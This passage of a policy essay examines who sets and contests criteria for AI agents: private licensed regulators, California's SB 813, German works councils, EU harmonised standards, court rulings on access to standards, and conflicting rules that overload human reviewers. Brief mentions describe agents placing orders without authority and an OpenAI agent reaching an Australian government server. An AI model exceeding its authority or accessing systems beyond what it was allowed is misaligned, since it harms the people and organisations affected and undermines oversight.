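Regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because they would all have to achieve the same outcome. If a government capped the share of orders that purchasing agents place without authority, one regulator might check a sample by hand while another compared every order with the company's bank records. The regulator that met the cap at lower cost would win customers. Hadfield and Clark expect this competition to attract investment in oversight tools that governments would not build themselves.

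The scheme suits harms that happen often enough to be counted. Suppose a regulator supervises five developers, and the government wants the risk of a catastrophe at each one to stay at 1% a year. A regulator that met this target would have no catastrophes in about 95% of years, and one that let the risk double would have none in about 90%, so the government could hardly tell them apart by their results.

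For risks like this, Hadfield and Clark would rely on an expert group. In their example, the group licenses a testing company only if its tests justify "high confidence" that a model will not help someone make a biological weapon. This is sensible, but the experts would judge methods instead of outcomes, and, as Cotra describes, there are no settled methods.

Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that a field with two or three developers may be too small to support several regulators, and that a regulator may be lenient with the companies it wants as customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were legally protected from liability for their errors and had no formal government oversight. The US aviation authority relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own 737 MAX and had too little money to check the work. A government would therefore still need its own experts and the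 will to revoke a licence, though supervising five or ten regulators might be easier than supervising a thousand companies.

Clark's employer, Anthropic, would be one of the companies choosing a regulator, so he has an interest in the design. But the original proposal predates Anthropic, and the model would give a government more power over the company than the White House accord does.

### How California changed SB 813

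California has passed a law that resembles part of this model. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version of SB 813 would have given companies civil immunity for harm caused by AI that a private body had certified. The state's attorney general would have designated the certifying bodies.

Legislators later reduced the reward to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could rebut, and then removed the presumption too. The successive versions appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom sponsored the bill. AI safety groups supported an intermediate version and technology trade associations opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Assembly passed the final bill 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and Governor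 Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

The bill's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. A verifier may charge the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm, a completed audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

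| | Hadfield and Clark's model | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company hire a verifier? | Yes | No |
| Who sets the goal? | The government | No single goal, since verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods |
| What can the state do to a poor verifier? | Suspend or revoke its licence | Suspend or end its designation |
| What does a company gain? | Permission to operate | An audit it can show to a court or customer |

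*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. Dropping the immunity was probably right. Under the first version, someone injured by an agent could have lost a lawsuit because of a certificate from a body they had never heard of. But the final law doesn't require companies to take part and gives them little reward if they do, so those that expect to pass are the most likely to volunteer. That could change if insurers or large customers start asking for an audit.

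### The case for the people who live with agents

People who work beside an agent see failures that its developer and officials would miss, and they often bear the consequences. Open-source maintainers already set criteria for this reason. Some workplaces have a similar, legally binding arrangement.

In Germany, an employer generally needs the agreement of its employees' elected works council before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can consult an expert at the employer's expense. This largely answers the objection that workers know too little about AI.

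A works council's power has limits. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did in those accounts. A works council also represents only employees. It might restrict how a purchasing agent records Dana Reed's work, but the supplier whose order the agent cancels has no say in the council's decisions.

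Public deliberation can include outsiders in setting criteria. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models, but the participants had no power to make it add more.

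A group like this could sensibly decide whether a person should approve every job rejection, but it is poorly suited to deciding how long an access token should last. Choosing who should take part is also hard, because a thousand Americans cannot speak for a job applicant in Dublin, and the people with the most at stake may not have time to attend.

| Who decides | Does it know enough? | Does it bear the cost of error? | Can anyone remove or overrule it? |
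|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About the agent, usually; about outsiders, often not | Partly, through lost customers and lawsuits | Owners and boards can, but outsiders need a law |
| Governments | Rarely without outside help | Mostly for visible failures | Voters and courts can, in a democracy |
| Licensed verifiers | Possibly, if companies pay enough for expertise | Only if failure costs them a licence or a lawsuit | The government can, if it is willing |
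| People who live with agents | About local harm, but less about the technology | Often more than anyone else | Employees can replace a works council; users usually can't replace maintainers |

The last column deserves the most weight. A decider that lacks knowledge can hire experts, and a law can make a decider pay for harm, but a decider that nobody can overrule may keep a bad criterion for years.

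### Commenting before a rule is final

The easiest way to contest a criterion is to comment on the draft. Anyone could respond to the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems or to NIST's questions about agents, and writing a response may take only a day. But the people who attend the drafting meetings have more influence on the text.

*Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires standards organisations to encourage small firms, consumers, and environmental and social groups to take part, and the EU can pay for some of their work. But these groups cannot vote on whether to adopt a standard the Commission has requested.

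KAN (2025), which represents occupational safety interests in German standardisation, finds that EU funding has given these groups more influence, but that they can attend only some of the meetings that might concern them. A large AI company, by contrast, can assign an employee to follow a committee for years. KAN also notes that other people affected by a standard may not fit any of the funded groups.

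The EU is reviewing the regulation. BusinessEurope (2026), an employers' lobby group, wants to keep consensus-based decisions and add a quality check on the Commission's draft requests for standards. The check could give companies another chance to influence a criterion before anyone else saw a draft, depending on who carried it out.

### Formal objections to a harmonised standard

Once a standard exists, Article 11 of the regulation allows EU governments and the European Parliament to object to it formally. Suppose the final standard on human oversight let the seller of an AI recruitment agent rely on a weekly review of rejected candidates, and a trade union thought this too weak to meet the AI Act's requirements. The union would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to object by sending the Commission a detailed explanation.

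The Commission then consults a committee of national officials or other experts. The Commission can refuse to cite the standard, cite only part of it, or withdraw an existing citation. After a withdrawal, the standard still exists, but following it no longer creates a presumption of compliance. The Commission must notify interested groups before it decides, and it publishes the outcome on a page called *Notification system*.

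A partial restriction can apply to a single clause. In 2015 the Commission kept its citation of a standard for earth-moving machines but removed the legal presumption from a clause on how well the driver can see. It could do the same to a clause on reaction time or automation bias. The Commission can also object to widely used standards. RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards* describes an objection to eleven medical standards, including the one on risk management.

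Article 11 sets no deadline for deciding an objection, and even a government's objection can fail. In 2015 Germany used a similar procedure for building products to object to standards for wooden flooring and sports surfaces, which it thought did not deal properly with harmful emissions. The Commission rejected the objections in 2017, and Germany lost its final court appeal in December 2020. An AI agent on sale throughout a dispute that long could have its underlying model replaced several times.

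### The right to read a standard

People need to read a criterion to challenge it properly, and standards bodies often charge for copies of their standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen international AI standards in 2022, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal texts, and Right to Know, an Irish nonprofit, challenged this practice in Europe. In 2018 they asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice overturned that judgment. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required their disclosure.

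Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that CEN and CENELEC maintained their standards were still under copyright. The nonprofits' lawyers instead predicted a "full reset" of the European system. The academic article *Is it really all about the money* points to the financial problem, since these organisations pay for their work by selling standards. If public money replaces those sales, taxpayers will take on costs that companies now partly cover, but a trade union or small business could check a standard for free.

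The judgment helps people contest an existing standard more than it helps them shape a new one, because the Court relied on the legal effects of a harmonised standard, which a draft does not yet have. Obtaining four documents through the courts also took more than five years.

In April 2026, the Court extended free access to certain international standards. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking had asked a regulator to enforce limits on cigarette emissions. The EU's tobacco directive relies on measurement methods in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the Court held that people must have free access to international standards that such a directive refers to. Clarke-Williams (2026) adds in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that the EU would be responsible for the costs.

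### Courts, inquiries, whistleblowers and rival criteria

A court can strike down a criterion that breaks a higher law or that a public body adopted by an improper procedure. It will not usually replace a lawful criterion with a better one. A supplier that thinks Anthropic's policy is too weak normally cannot ask a court to annul it, because a company's voluntary policy is not a public act. The supplier would have to wait for harm and then argue that Anthropic had been careless.

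Legislators can investigate a weak criterion even if it is lawful. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a committee of the US House of Representatives spent 18 months examining how Boeing and the aviation authority had certified the plane. Congress then tightened the certification rules in December 2020. Outsiders can easily send evidence to an inquiry, but they cannot make legislators open one.

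Employees may know that a criterion is failing before anyone outside the company. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, and the EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. But an employee who only thinks that a 30-minute reaction time is too long may have no protection. Speaking out can also cost employees money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public.

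Critics can also publish their own criterion, as LLVM and Matplotlib did for contributions from agents, and hope that others copy it. This requires few resources and no permission, but companies can respond with one that is easier to meet. For example, environmental groups and businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993 to certify timber, and forest owners launched a competing scheme six years later, which let sellers choose whichever label suited them.

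| Route | Who can start it | What it can achieve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Usually the body writing the rule; anyone can then comment | A change to the draft | Staff time, especially for meetings |
| Formal objection | An EU government or the European Parliament | Loss of a standard's legal effect | Political effort, often years |
| Court review | Someone the law allows to sue | Annulment of an unlawful rule | Lawyers and years of delay |
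| Legislative inquiry | Legislators | Evidence, publicity and perhaps a new law | Little for witnesses, much for the company |
| Whistleblowing | An insider | Disclosure of a hidden failure | Possibly a career |
| Rival criterion | Anyone with enough expertise | A change only if others adopt it | Research and persuasion |

A large provider can afford nearly all of these routes, while a small supplier can realistically afford only to comment, complain to a legislator or join a trade association. Free access to standards narrows that gap a little. Paying for consumer groups and small firms to attend meetings would probably narrow it more, because they could object before the text was settled.

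### When criteria conflict

Two criteria conflict when one requires what the other forbids. For example, a customer's contract might require a company to keep every agent log for five years, while data protection law requires it to delete personal data sooner. The law would prevail, and the company would have to delete or anonymise part of the log. Criteria can also differ without conflicting. New York's deadline for reporting an incident is shorter than California's usual one, so a company that meets New York's normally meets both.

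Several parties' rules can also apply to one action. A provider's default may let an agent submit code without approval, while the company using the agent requires a manager's approval and the open-source project receiving the code bans agents altogether. In practice the strictest rule usually prevails, because permission from one party does not oblige the others to accept the agent.

Oversight can weaken when every layer asks for human approval. Suppose the purchasing agent's provider, the company and an insurer each require approval for a separate 5% of its actions. The reviewer then has 180 requests a day instead of 60, and six hours of work instead of two. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the reviewer would catch a smaller share of the dangerous requests. Someone should therefore be responsible for the total number of approvals, not just for each rule.

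Legislators making rules for several jurisdictions have to choose between a common minimum that each jurisdiction can add to and a uniform rule that allows no additions. The AI Act is mostly uniform, but it lets EU countries keep or adopt laws that protect workers better. The regulation requires national standards bodies to withdraw any standard that conflicts with a new harmonised one. ARI disagrees over the same choice with the members of Congress who want to override state AI laws.

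Uniform rules are cheaper for companies and protect people in places with weak regulators. Local variation lets a government test a stricter rule and limits the damage if the common rule is wrong. The case for a common minimum is strongest for containing agents and warning victims. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government server, and Australia could not have supervised OpenAI's agents itself. Countries have more room to differ on when a person must approve a job rejection or a welfare payment, since they disagree about what they owe applicants.

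Hadfield and Clark think licensed regulators could make it easier for companies to deal with rules that vary between countries. In one of their examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition for bias using three methods. Canada licenses all seven, Japan six and the United Arab Emirates four. A company that hires a regulator licensed in all three countries can sell in all three, although it may still have to meet different targets. The countries don't need a treaty, which can be hard to agree on, as a twenty-year effort to harmonise medical device rules worldwide shows. But a small country could come under pressure to license whichever regulator the largest companies already use.

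The EU's decision to make standards free could also cause European and international standards to diverge. European standards bodies often adopt texts from ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, which charge for them. The two organisations sued the Commission in December 2024, arguing that it had failed to consult them before disclosing standards, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025). IBF Solutions warns that Europe may no longer be able to adopt international texts as easily. A company that sells agents worldwide could then have to pass different tests of human oversight in Europe and elsewhere.
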